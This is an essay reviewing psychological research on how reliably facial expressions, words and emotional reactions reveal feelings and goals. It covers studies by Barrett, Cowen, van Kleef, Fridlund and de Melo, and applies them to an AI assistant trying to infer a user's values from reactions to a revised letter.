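The Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is also an unreliable sign of happiness, although psychologists long thought it showed real happiness. People can produce it deliberately, and many happy people don't show it. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners made a Duchenne smile in one study, and 25 of 119 in the other. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than a fighter's reported happiness did.

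### What faces do reveal

Few researchers on either side think each facial expression matches exactly one emotion. Even Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who defend the view that emotions have distinctive expressions, write that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between facial movements and emotional experience, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues. Keltner and Alan Cowen, formerly of Hume AI, argue that research on six emotions and their standard facial expressions has missed most of what people express.

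In their largest test of this idea, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, including ones of births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. The participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, chose from 34 emotions to describe what they felt. Facial reactions to a video, averaged across many people, predicted the average reported feelings well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan.

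With a recording of one person, the correlation fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Even these figures are for predicting what the average viewer felt, not what the person in the recording felt. Cowen and colleagues found that faces reflected people's individual experiences, but they could not determine how accurately, because they didn't know how reliable each person's report was.

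A developer might learn from the faces of thousands of users that a new version of an assistant annoys people more than the old one. One user's face would be much less useful for deciding whether that user dislikes a particular letter.

A webcam in ordinary use may also record less facial expression than the experiment did, because Cowen and colleagues told participants to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings. Some emotions looked alike even in the averaged data. Participants' reports varied along 21 dimensions, but the researchers could distinguish only 12 from facial expressions, and sadness and anger fell on the same dimension. An assistant that can't tell these two apart can't tell whether the user blames anybody.

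Scherer holds that appraisals directly affect expression. If so, observers could infer the appraisals from facial movements and then name the emotion. Scherer and colleagues tested this by varying individual movements in computer-animated faces, and participants inferred the appraisals and emotions that the theory predicted.

The animations show only how people interpret a face, not whether real faces move that way. For evidence about real faces, Scherer and colleagues rely on other experiments, in which researchers changed how participants appraised a situation and measured the electrical activity of their facial muscles. The results largely agree with the theory. For instance, the muscle that lowers the eyebrows responds to obstacles, so a frown gives some information about whether the user faces one.

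But the theory also predicts lowered eyebrows when an event is sudden or unpleasant. Even if Scherer and colleagues are right, the user may have frowned because the new draft appeared suddenly, because it reads badly, or because it leaves out something they wanted.

Lange, Heerdink and van Kleef (2021) take a more favourable view of emotion perception. Their review, *Reading emotions, reading people*, concludes that observers can accurately perceive emotions from faces, bodies, voices, words and symbols, and that context informs their perception further. Barrett and colleagues' low figures are for faces alone, so the two views conflict less than they may seem to. In everyday life, people usually also hear a voice, see a posture and know something about the situation.

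### Guessing what happened from a face

In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett illustrates the importance of context with a close-up of a woman's face, which takes on a different emotional meaning once readers learn that she is Serena Williams and has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A single photograph, chosen for its effect, doesn't show how often such misreadings occur. Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022) measured this with a game show in *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*.

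In the British programme *Golden Balls*, two contestants each secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. The players then reveal their choices at the same time in front of an audience.

Houlihan and colleagues made 88 silent five-second clips of this moment, each showing one player, with 22 clips for each of the four possible outcomes. They removed anything that gave away the result. The jackpots averaged about $25,600. They explained the rules to 93 observers, who watched every clip, saw the size of the jackpot and guessed what both players had chosen.

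| Player in the clip | Opponent | The player gets | Observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Split | Half | Correct in 54.1% of cases |
| Split | Stole | Nothing | Mostly correct; the most common mistake was that both had stolen |
| Stole | Split | Everything | More often that the player had split and lost than the correct answer |
| Stole | Stole | Nothing | Correct in 15.9% of cases; the most common guess was that both had split |

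Observers were right 36.6% of the time on average, against 25% by chance, and none were right more than 53% of the time. They could not reliably tell players who had won money from players who had won nothing. Houlihan and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Albanie and Vedaldi that used clips from another game show. Observers in that experiment only had to judge whether the event had been financially good or bad, and they were right 62% of the time, against 50% by chance.

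Observers' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. When they were most confident about both choices, they did better on clips of players who had split, but worse when both players had stolen. For players who had stolen and won, confidence made no reliable difference. Developers of emotion-recognition software could easily make the mistake of relying on confidence by keeping only the software's confident predictions. If its confidence were related to accuracy in the same way as the observers', this would improve accuracy in some cases and reduce it in others.

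The observers' mistakes were not random. Houlihan and colleagues asked 135 other people which emotions they saw in the clips. They gave another 164 a description of the game and its result, and asked which emotions they would expect. In both groups, the median correlation between one person's ratings and the others' average rating was 0.66. So people agreed fairly well about the emotions, even though observers of the same clips were bad at working out what had happened.

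The researchers then built a statistical model that selected the outcome whose expected emotions best matched the emotions people saw in the face. The model reproduced most of the observers' mistakes, including the tendency to think that two players who had both stolen had shared the money. The observers seem to have read these players' expressions as happy and chosen a happy outcome to explain them.

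The experiment doesn't show whether the players were unhappy, because nobody asked them how they felt. Somebody who steals and gets nothing may be relieved not to have been cheated. In that case, the observers read the emotion correctly but were wrong about what would cause it. Or the player may have smiled for the cameras to hide disappointment. Either way, looking pleased did not mean that the player had got what they wanted.

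Unlike these observers, the assistant knows how it changed the letter. But it doesn't know what the user was expecting or which sentence they were reading when they frowned. A smile may be just as misleading, because a user who finds the fishing trip missing may laugh at how badly the assistant understood the letter.

### Software and people's own reports

A program that recognises emotions from faces has to detect facial movements and then interpret them. Barrett and colleagues report that in 2017, software agreed with expert coders about facial movements more than 90% of the time under ideal laboratory conditions, but less than 83% of the time in a competition with everyday images. Detection will probably keep improving, but detecting every frown doesn't establish what the frowns mean. Recital 44 of the EU's AI Act refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that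 infer emotions, and lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability among their shortcomings.

Recent comparisons of facial expressions with people's own reports have produced mixed results. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (2026), Korean adults watched emotional videos while software scored their faces. The scores for positive expressions correlated strongly with reported joy, but the scores for negative expressions did not correlate significantly with reported sadness. The sad expressions were generally faint, so the software may have had little to measure.

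The results were better in *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (2026), which tested a program called FaceReader. FaceReader's ratings of how pleasant people's feelings were correlated with people's own ratings at 0.46 in one group and 0.87 in another. In the second group, its scores for anger and sadness also matched people's reports fairly well. But its ratings of arousal, or how activated people felt, did not correlate significantly with people's own ratings in either group.

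Software can also miss a strong feeling because the face doesn't show it. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes a test in which an automated vehicle drove in a dynamic style and a pedestrian crossed its path. The researchers chose this condition for the facial analysis because it caused the most discomfort. The software could always detect the faces of 24 participants, but for 15 of them it classified every expression as neutral both times the pedestrian crossed. A developer who took the absence of a frown as a sign of satisfaction would have concluded that most of these 24 passengers were satisfied.

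Culture also affects how well a model can infer feelings from faces. When Cowen and colleagues trained a model on American faces and applied it to Japanese ones, its predictions correlated at only 0.01 with the feelings Japanese viewers reported. A model trained on Japanese faces reached 0.80. Most of the gap came from intensity, because Japanese participants moved their faces less. After the researchers adjusted for each country's typical intensity, the American model's correlation rose to 0.67. This correction is fairly simple, but the Japanese sample had only 61 people, and a developer would still have to know which correction suits which user.

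The United States and Japan are also both industrialised, and the differences may be greater elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues cite research in which Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand saw threat or anger in the wide-eyed, gasping face that many psychologists regard as the expression of fear. At the time, no published study had measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events, so nobody knew whether these people make the faces psychologists expect.

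### What words add

Unlike a face, words can state what an emotion is about. A user who types "I'm annoyed that you cut the fishing trip" has named the emotion, the event and, in effect, the goal. Many messages are less explicit. "Oh great, no fishing trip" is a complaint phrased as praise. "That's fine, thank you" may express satisfaction or only good manners. "No!!" is clearly emotional but doesn't mention what the emotion is about. "This makes me so sad" may be about the letter or the death.

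Human readers often misjudge what a writer felt. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the emotions people reported while writing to customer service with the emotions outside annotators saw in their messages. Agreement averaged only about 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Annotators read some messages as neutral when the writers had reported annoyance, and saw a desire in others when the writers had reported feeling neutral.

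This is a problem for AI systems because developers usually train emotion-recognition models on the judgements of outside annotators. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast recordings that listeners had rated, then tested them on monologues of about two minutes, whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means none.

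Two models that used transcripts to rate how positive or negative a speaker felt matched other listeners' ratings quite well, with agreement scores of 0.62 and 0.64. Their agreement with the speakers' own ratings was only about half as high, at 0.32 and 0.31. A model that used the sound to rate how calm or excited the speaker felt scored 0.48 against the listeners' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own.

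However, the models were hardly worse than people. When El-Tawil and colleagues averaged the human listeners' ratings over each monologue, the ratings' agreement with the speakers about positive and negative feelings was 0.35. A model trained on listeners' ratings can learn to match their judgments, but it also learns their mistakes about what the speaker feels.

Listeners and speakers agreed much more in a second collection of recordings, in which actors rated their own emotions after watching themselves on video. Their agreement on positive and negative feelings was 0.78. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay probably explains much of the difference. The actors may have judged their own performances much as a stranger would, in which case the higher figure doesn't mean that listeners could better tell what the actors felt at the time.

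The most hopeful result is that a language model predicted speakers' feelings better when the subject mattered more to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had the model rate the personal significance of each monologue from 1 to 5, then checked how well the model predicted the speakers' positive and negative feelings. Agreement reached 0.80 for the most significant monologues and fell to nearly zero for the least significant. If this holds more widely, people's words reveal their feelings best when they talk about something they care about, which is when an assistant has most to learn.

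But the same language model rated the significance and predicted the feelings, and it may have given high ratings to monologues in which people described their feelings openly. Messages to an assistant are usually shorter and less personal than these monologues. A request like "Make it fit on the card" may matter a great deal to the user but not sound important.

In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) compared faces and words in the same conversations. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 talked with a humanoid robot about subjects such as family and animals, then reported what they had felt. One program analysed their faces, and a language model analysed their words. The language model was considerably more reliable. People often looked serious and concentrated even when they reported positive emotions, which Dragut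 and colleagues call a "poker face" effect.

Twenty people are too few to establish how large the difference is. The comparison was also uneven, because the language model had the history of a conversation with the robot that was meant to evoke a particular emotion, such as joy or sadness, while the other program had only the face. Some of the language model's advantage may have come from that context rather than from the participants' words. An assistant that can read the whole conversation about the letter would benefit in the same way, but it would still have no information about the trains to the funeral unless the user mentioned them.

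## Emotion as social information

People often misread each other's faces and messages but still act on them. The psychologist Gerben van Kleef's theory of how they do so, emotions as social information (EASI), holds that people use each other's emotions to work out what others want. This seems to support the idea that an AI system could learn from a user's frown. But the theory also treats expressions as a way of influencing people, and a frown meant to influence someone may not show how the user feels.

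*An interpersonal approach to emotion in social decision making* (Van Kleef, de Dreu and Manstead, 2010) starts from the problem that people rarely know each other's goals or how much each goal matters. Asking doesn't always help, because people may hide what they want or lie about it. An emotion is useful evidence because it is about something in particular and reflects how the person appraises it.

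### Two routes from an expression to a response

Suppose you hand in a report two days late, and the colleague who needed it is angry. According to EASI, your colleague's anger can affect what you do in two ways.

One is the inferential process, in which you draw conclusions from your colleague's anger. Anger usually involves blame, and you know that the report was late and your colleague had to present it this morning, so you conclude that they blame you. You may also conclude that they now think you are unreliable, or that people in this office take deadlines seriously. So you apologise and finish the next report on time.

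The other is your affective reaction, which is what the anger makes you feel. You might get angry too and snap back, feel afraid, or like your colleague less and start avoiding them. You can react in any of these ways without working out what the anger was about.

Sometimes both routes lead to the same behaviour. If your colleague is in tears, you may conclude that they need help and also feel sad enough to want to give it. The routes are more likely to conflict when your colleague is angry, because you may conclude that you are at fault and should apologise, but also get angry yourself and want to argue.

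Van Kleef and Côté (2022), in *The Social Effects of Emotions*, name two things that determine which route matters more. The first is how thoroughly the observer processes information, which depends on motivation and ability. The second is whether the expression seems appropriate, meaning the right emotion for the situation, at about the right strength. You are more likely to learn something from your colleague's anger if you have time to think and the anger seems fair. If you are rushing to another meeting, or your colleague screams at you over a ten-minute delay, you will probably act on your own feelings.

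Van Kleef and colleagues describe an experiment on the first factor. Teams of four worked on a task, and then a leader, played by an actor, gave them standard feedback on a screen, either angrily or happily. Teams whose members were inclined to think things through did better after the angry feedback, because they inferred that they had been doing badly. The other teams did better with the happy leader. The researchers had decided in advance which teams would see an angry leader, so the anger contained no information about a team's work, and the inference was unfounded even though it led to better work.

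### Negotiating with an angry buyer

Much of the evidence for the inferential process comes from studies of negotiation. *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead, 2004) reports three experiments in which students bargained by computer with somebody they couldn't see. In the first, 128 students at the University of Amsterdam had to sell a batch of mobile phones. They negotiated the price, the warranty period and the length of the service contract, and could earn up to 760 points. The more points they earned, the more lottery tickets they received, but only if they reached a deal, so they had reason both to hold out and to give way.

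The buyer was really a program that made the same series of offers to everyone. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the students read a note about what the buyer intended to offer next. Some students saw notes with angry remarks, such as "This offer makes me really angry", others saw notes with happy remarks, and a third group saw only the intended offers. The researchers told all the students that the buyer didn't know anyone would see the notes, so that the emotions would seem sincere.

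Over six rounds, students with an angry buyer lowered their demands by an average of 210 points, compared with 173 for those with an unemotional buyer and 122 for those with a happy buyer. Students with an angry buyer also reported feeling angrier themselves. If their own anger had guided them, they should have become more stubborn, so strategic thinking seems to have outweighed their emotional reactions.

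The second experiment, with 103 students, examined that thinking. It varied how much the buyer conceded. Afterwards, the students estimated the least favourable terms the buyer would have accepted, on a scale from 1 to 15 where a higher number meant a more demanding buyer. The table shows the results from van Kleef's thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004).

| Buyer's concessions | Estimated limit, angry buyer | Estimated limit, happy buyer | Points conceded to angry buyer | Points conceded to happy buyer |
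|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8.98 | 7.17 | 240 | 73 |
| Moderate | 8.38 | 8.06 | 219 | 146 |
| Large | 7.50 | 7.38 | 208 | 166 |

When the buyer made only small concessions, students thought the angry buyer was more demanding and conceded more than three times as many points. Their estimates of how demanding the buyer was explained part of the effect of anger on their concessions. When the buyer made large concessions, emotion had no reliable effect, presumably because the offers already showed that a deal was likely. So the students sensibly relied on emotion most when they had little other evidence.

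The students used the buyer's emotion to estimate a limit they couldn't observe, which is encouraging for inferring a user's values from emotional reactions. But their estimates were wrong, because the angry and happy buyers were the same program, which accepted or rejected demands regardless of the remarks it showed. The experiments show that people infer a tough limit from anger, but not whether angry buyers in real life have tougher limits.

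Van Kleef and colleagues summarise another experiment, in which negotiators came closer to identifying a goal. They had several issues to settle, and both sides could do better than an even split if each gave way on the issues it cared about less. When the opponent responded to an issue with anger rather than happiness, negotiators inferred that the issue was important to the opponent. They then gave way on it and stood firm on what mattered more to themselves. An assistant could reason the same way about a user who frowned when it cut a paragraph from a letter but not when it changed the greeting.

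### Deciding who was to blame

The negotiators knew what had provoked the emotion. Van Doorn, van Kleef and van der Pligt (2015), in *Deriving meaning from others' emotions*, tested what people conclude from an emotion when they don't know its cause. In the first of their three studies, 70 Americans read about a friend who had ordered a phone online and gone to collect it from a shop, where a salesperson dealt with the order. The story left out what went wrong, but the friend became either angry or regretful while telling it. Readers of the angry version were more likely to think somebody else had caused the emotion, and readers of the regretful version were more likely to think the friend had caused it.

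The second study, with 179 people, used a story about a car accident and added a version in which the friend showed no emotion. Readers rated how responsible each driver was from 1 to 7.

| Emotion the friend showed | Friend responsible | Somebody else responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.53 | 4.65 |
| None | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Regret | 4.62 | 3.39 |

Readers divided responsibility evenly between the friend and the other person when no emotion was mentioned. They held the other person more responsible if the friend was angry, and the friend more responsible if the friend felt regret. In the third study, 125 people each read one of four versions of a story about a job interview. Anger made them think the interview had been less fair. Van Doorn and colleagues also expected a disappointed friend to make readers blame circumstances beyond anyone's control, but found no such effect.

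These conclusions match the appraisals that tend to go with anger and regret, so the readers seem to have understood reasonably well how emotions work. But nobody in the stories was actually responsible for anything, so the studies couldn't test whether the readers were right. A driver who runs a red light may still be furious with the driver of the car they hit. The readers were also told the friend's emotion directly, so they didn't have the difficulty of interpreting a face.

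Even someone who read the friend's emotion accurately would have learned only whom the friend blamed. A candidate who is angry after an interview may have wanted the job, or may have already decided to turn the company down and wanted only to be treated with respect.

### Informative does not mean accurate

An observer can learn a good deal from an expression when they already know the situation. The negotiators knew what was for sale, which terms were still open and which offer the buyer had just seen, so they only needed the buyer's emotion to choose among a few possibilities. A tutor who sees a student frown at the third line of a proof is in a similar position, and so is a writing assistant that has changed a single sentence and sees the user's reaction.

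It also helps if the observer can tell what the emotion is directed at. In experiments that van Kleef and colleagues describe, negotiators conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one when the anger was about their offer, but less when the opponent was angry with them personally. Van Kleef and Côté also report that people tend to attribute anger to their own behaviour if the other person was happy before, but to the other person's character if that person was angry throughout. By the same logic, an assistant has better evidence that a user dislikes a new draft if the user was cheerful before seeing it than if the user had been angry all morning.

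EASI explains how observers reach such conclusions, whether right or wrong, and some are probably wrong. Van Kleef and Côté cite research in which participants offered men a higher salary when they expressed anger rather than sadness, while the trend for women was the opposite. Participants attributed the men's emotions to the situation, and so treated them as information about it, but attributed the women's emotions to their personalities. In a study of jury decisions, anger helped white men who disagreed with the majority influence the verdict, but other jurors dismissed angry women and African Americans as "emotional".

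If observers treat one juror's anger as evidence about the case but the same anger in another juror as a character flaw, they are responding to something other than what the anger reveals. An AI system trained on such judgements could treat a woman's complaint about a bad answer as less informative than the same complaint from a man.

### Expressions as a means of influence

People know that others respond to their emotions, and they sometimes take advantage of it. *Emotions as agents of social influence* (Van Kleef, 2017) mentions managers who pretend to be angry to influence their staff, and people who show happiness to be liked. Anecdotal evidence suggests that people also display sadness to get help.

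The experiments suggest when this is likely to help a negotiator. Anger won concessions in the negotiations over the sale of phones. Disappointment can work too, and van Kleef and colleagues report that negotiators conceded more to a disappointed opponent if they believed the opponent was cooperative. But showing honest satisfaction can hurt a negotiator, because the other side concludes that a happy opponent will settle for less. Showing guilt hurts for a similar reason, since the other side takes it as a sign that the negotiator has asked for too much and will now give something back.

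Someone using an assistant can have an incentive to hide their reactions from it, even though they aren't usually its opponent. If the assistant stops revising a letter when its user smiles, a user who likes the draft but wants one more improvement has a reason not to smile.

Expressions also follow display rules, which are social rules about which emotions people may show in a given situation. Guests at a funeral try not to laugh, and waiters are supposed to smile at rude customers. *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions* (Hideg and van Kleef, 2017) describes two ways employees follow such rules. In surface acting, they change what they show but not what they feel. In deep acting, they change the feeling as well, so the expression is genuine. A waiter could do this by thinking of a happy memory before going to the table.

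*The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and van Kleef, 2013) compared faked anger with real anger. In a face-to-face negotiation, people demanded more from someone who faked anger than from someone who showed no emotion, because the faked anger reduced their trust. In a second experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool—If It's Real*, participants set a price for a car after watching a video of a potential buyer who showed fake anger, real anger or no emotion. They asked the most from the buyer with fake anger and the least from the buyer with real anger, who seemed tougher.

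Faking anger can also do damage that lasts beyond the negotiation. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna et al., 2016) reports four studies in which pretending to be angry brought little benefit, made people genuinely angry, and reduced trust on both sides.

Many AI assistants work mainly with text, which may make them especially easy to mislead with faked emotion. Hideg and van Kleef cite research showing that people can reliably identify inauthentic expressions, so an AI system might learn to discount them. But these findings come mostly from situations with a face or a voice, and typed words offer fewer signs of pretence. The anger in the 2004 negotiations was a line of text with no feeling behind it, and it still won concessions.

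Deep acting is even harder to deal with, because the person actually feels the emotion. If a buyer deliberately gets into a rage before making an offer, an observer who sees anger is right. But the buyer got angry as a bargaining tactic, so the observer would be wrong to conclude that the seller's price caused the anger.

The third of the 2004 experiments separated emotions that people reveal unintentionally from those they choose to communicate. The 77 students again read private notes that supposedly revealed the buyer's true feelings, but also received messages the buyer knew they would see. When the messages were happy, the students demanded an average of 465 points if the private notes were angry and 541 if the notes were happy. When the messages were angry, the private notes made no reliable difference to their demands. Van Kleef attributes this to fear, which the angry messages increased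 and which seems to have distracted students from the notes.

### Faces as signals of intent

The psychologist Alan Fridlund goes further than van Kleef and questions whether facial expressions show emotions at all. On the traditional view, a face shows what a person feels, though display rules or deliberate faking can distort it. Fridlund's behavioural ecology view treats facial expressions as tools for dealing with other people, with no necessary connection to emotion. As van Kleef and Côté explain, the traditional view takes tears as a sign of distress and laughter as a sign of joy, while Fridlund takes tears to signal a desire for support and laughter a desire for friendly contact, whether or not the person is distressed or joyful.

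Fridlund tested the idea in 1991 by having people watch a pleasant film. Some watched with a friend, some watched alone, and some watched alone but believed that a friend was watching the same film in another room. The more social the situation, the more people smiled, even when they only imagined a friend watching elsewhere. Their reported emotions didn't follow this pattern. The judo champions who smiled mainly when they interacted with an audience also fit Fridlund's view.

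This doesn't prove that faces are unrelated to feelings. The studies of facial expressions across many emotions found a modest connection with feelings, and smiles at a pleasant film may depend on company much more than gasps of horror do. An expression can also reflect both an emotion and a social motive. But if Fridlund is even partly right, a user's smile depends on who they think is watching as well as how they feel about the letter.

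Van Kleef and Côté think observers can often manage without settling this dispute, because tears usually invite comfort and laughter usually invites friendliness, whatever caused them. Strategic expression may therefore be less of a problem, since a deliberate display still reveals what the person wants the observer to do. If a user exaggerates a scowl to get a quicker correction, the assistant can safely conclude that they want a correction. In some ways a deliberate scowl is better evidence than a spontaneous one, because it is definitely meant for the assistant and isn't a reaction to something else, such as the trains to the funeral.

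The reply works well for simple repairs, where the assistant only needs to know that it should try again, but less well when the assistant needs to know how much something matters. A buyer who feigns fury over a price of $140 wants a discount but may be willing to pay the full price, so a seller who concludes that the buyer can't afford the phones could be wrong. Since values guide people's choices when two things they care about conflict, strategic expressions are likely to be most misleading about the priorities that a system would need to learn.

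A polite smile causes a different problem because it may not show that the person likes what they're smiling at. Someone who smiles at a friend's clumsy letter may want to spare the friend's feelings or end the conversation, without wanting more letters like it.

### When the observer is a machine

EASI is a theory about people observing other people. An AI assistant can do something like the inferential process by combining a user's frown with what it knows about the letter. It doesn't need a counterpart to the observer's affective reaction, but training that penalises frowns could change its behaviour in a similar way, by teaching it to avoid whatever makes users frown without working out why.

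Users may also show less emotion with an AI system than with a person. If expressions are partly tools for influencing others, people should have less use for them when no one is there to influence. The neutral faces of the passengers in the automated vehicle and the serious faces of the people talking to a robot fit this prediction. But neither study had a comparison group with a human driver or conversation partner, so the same people might have shown the same expressions with a human.

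*It's Only a Computer* (2014), by Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues, provides a better comparison. Participants answered health questions from an on-screen character. Some believed a person was controlling the character, and others believed it was automated. Those who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, worried less about the impression they made, and showed their sadness more intensely. So people don't always express less to machines. However, the study is more than a decade old, and people who now talk to AI systems every day may behave differently.

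Display rules could explain both patterns. People often hide sadness from strangers and feign cheerfulness for them. If these rules are weaker with a machine, an assistant should see more sadness and fewer polite smiles than a human helper would. Each expression would then be more sincere, and so more informative. But a system that had learned about emotions from conversations between people could still misinterpret a user's expression. Between colleagues, the absence of a smile may be a sign that something is wrong, but most people probably don't smile at software even when nothing is wrong.

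Anger may change even more when it is directed at an AI system, because it carries less risk. Van Kleef and Côté describe negotiators who excluded angry people from profitable coalitions, and others who gave in to an angry opponent and later took revenge by assigning them unpleasant tasks. These risks give people a reason to save their anger for things that matter. A user who types in capitals at an assistant doesn't expect it to take revenge, so the capitals may express anything from fury to mild impatience. An observer used to human conversation would probably overestimate how much the user cares.

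Users can also learn which expressions of emotion get results. If an assistant takes more care after an angry message, people will learn to send angry messages when they want more care.

The students in the third negotiation experiment relied on the private notes because they thought the buyer didn't know anybody would read them. A developer who wanted equally unguarded reactions would have to record users without their knowledge, which is a serious violation of privacy. If the developer asks for consent, users know they are being recorded, and some of them will put on expressions for the camera.

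## Working back from a reaction to a goal

Even if the frown is sincere and the assistant correctly reads it as annoyance, the assistant still has to work out what the user wanted. It can't tell this from the annoyance alone, because an appraisal doesn't specify which concern is at stake, but it also knows what it did to the letter. Psychologists have studied how people combine an emotion with an event to infer a goal, and some have described the process with equations. These equations can be used to calculate how much a frown should change the assistant's estimate of the user's goal.

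### Reverse appraisal

A person's emotion depends on their goals and beliefs as well as on the event, so an observer who knows the event and sees the emotion can try to work back to the goals and beliefs. *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014) calls this "reverse appraisal". The observer needs to know the event because the same expression can follow from different goals. Someone who smiles after winning a game of chess probably wanted to win, but someone who smiles after losing to a six-year-old may have wanted to lose.

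Hareli and Hess (2019), in *The Reverse Engineering of Emotions*, argue that people can work back from a reaction to a goal because they have informal theories about emotions, which largely agree with appraisal theory. For example, when people learn that a teacher reacted angrily to a student's failure, they infer that the teacher thinks the student didn't try. They infer from pity that the teacher thinks the student lacks ability, and from guilt that the teacher accepts responsibility.

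Observers also draw conclusions about character from emotional reactions. In a 2010 study by Hareli and Hess, participants imagined interviewing a job candidate who described a failure at work and said they had reacted with anger, sadness or no emotion. The participants rated the candidate's personality and how the candidate had probably seen the failure. Angry candidates seemed more aggressive, partly because participants thought these candidates had seen the situation as urgent. Candidates who showed no emotion seemed colder, partly because participants thought these candidates had found the failure less unpleasant. The candidates were fictional, so the study shows how people reason about emotions but not whether their conclusions are right.

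Hareli and Hess think reverse appraisal can even reveal values. If someone gets angry at an injustice, an observer can conclude that the event is unjust by that person's values. But describing the event as an injustice already assumes much of that conclusion. An observer who knows only that a colleague got angry when somebody else was promoted can't tell whether the colleague cares about fairness or wanted the job.

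Observers sometimes have to come up with an explanation themselves. In another study by the same psychologists, participants who saw someone react with fear to a cute kitten concluded that the person had a phobia of cats. An AI system that chose from a fixed list of explanations could reach this conclusion only if the list included phobias.

### Why a smile has no fixed meaning

De Melo and colleagues tested reverse appraisal in five experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. A player would therefore like to know whether the other intends to cooperate.

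In their first experiment, 40 participants played 25 rounds against Ethan, an animated character. Ethan defected in the first round and then copied whatever the participant had done in the previous round. For some participants, Ethan smiled when both players had cooperated and looked regretful when he had defected and they had cooperated. For the others, he did the reverse. Participants cooperated 45% of the time with the Ethan who smiled at mutual cooperation and 24% of the time with the other. Both versions showed the same two expressions, so the difference came from which event each expression followed.

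In the second experiment, 926 people imagined playing one round and watched Ethan react to the result. Some saw his face, some read a statement of the matching appraisal, some got both and some got neither. For joy, the statement was "I like this outcome". For regret, Ethan said he didn't like the outcome and blamed himself for it. The table shows how likely participants thought Ethan was to cooperate in the next round, from 1 to 7.

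| What happened, and how Ethan reacted | No reaction shown | Face only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, joy | 3.70 | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Both cooperated, regret | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| Ethan exploited the participant, joy | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 |
| Ethan exploited the participant, regret | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 |

The statements had much the same effect as the faces, as we would expect if people use a face mainly to work out the appraisal behind it. Joy after exploitation made no reliable difference, probably because participants already assumed that someone who had just done well at their expense was pleased about it.

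The next two experiments examined what participants inferred from the expressions. In one, 145 students played 15 rounds and said how they thought Ethan viewed the result before choosing their next move. In the other, 1,256 people imagined every combination of four outcomes and five expressions, including anger and sadness. De Melo and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the expressions' effect on cooperation came through these inferences. For example, participants were more likely to cooperate when Ethan smiled after mutual cooperation, because they inferred that he liked the result, and when he showed regret after exploiting them, because they inferred that he blamed himself.

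Mediation analyses rely on correlations, so the fifth experiment manipulated the appraisals directly. Another 426 people read statements of Ethan's appraisals without seeing any emotion on his face, and their expectations followed a similar pattern. Together, the experiments are good evidence that people infer an appraisal from an expression and then an intention from the appraisal, but weaker evidence that these inferences are correct. In the first experiment, both versions of Ethan followed the same strategy, so participants who thought one was less cooperative were wrong.

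In the experiment with 1,256 people, Ethan's expression had no reliable effect, averaged over the four outcomes, on whether participants expected him to cooperate. Its effect depended on what had just happened. A smile raised their expectations after mutual cooperation and lowered them after mutual defection. An AI system that gave every smile the same score would lose most of this information. De Melo and colleagues recommend that a machine use the context to work out the mental state behind a person's smile, rather than simply treat the smile as a reward.

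### Inferring desires and beliefs together

A user's reaction to a letter depends on both what they want and what they believe about the letter. Someone who skims the draft and wrongly thinks the fishing trip is missing will frown just as if the assistant had cut it. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied how people infer both at once. They use "desire" for what this section calls a goal.

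Their participants read about Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. Grace may want John to live or to die, and she may believe that he was on that plane or that he took a different, safe flight. Participants found out whether John survived and saw a picture of Grace's face when she heard the news. They then rated how plausible each of the four combinations of desire and belief was. In later experiments, they also saw Grace's face before she heard the news, or read a different story, in which Grace puts a white powder in John's coffee, believing it to be either sugar or poison.

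Wu and colleagues modelled these judgments with Bayes' rule. Let $D$ be Grace's desire, $B$ her belief, $A$ her action, $O$ the outcome, $R_0$ her reaction to the outcome she expects and $R_1$ her reaction to the actual outcome. Then

$$P(B,D \mid A,O,R_0,R_1) \propto P(R_1 \mid B,D,A,O) \, P(R_0 \mid B,D,A) \, P(A \mid B,D) \, P(B,D).$$

The last term is how plausible the combination of belief and desire is before any other evidence. The other terms are how likely Grace would be to act as she did, and to make each facial expression, if she had that belief and desire. A combination scores highly if it was plausible to begin with and predicts everything the observer saw. In the plane-crash story Grace does nothing, so the term for her action drops out.

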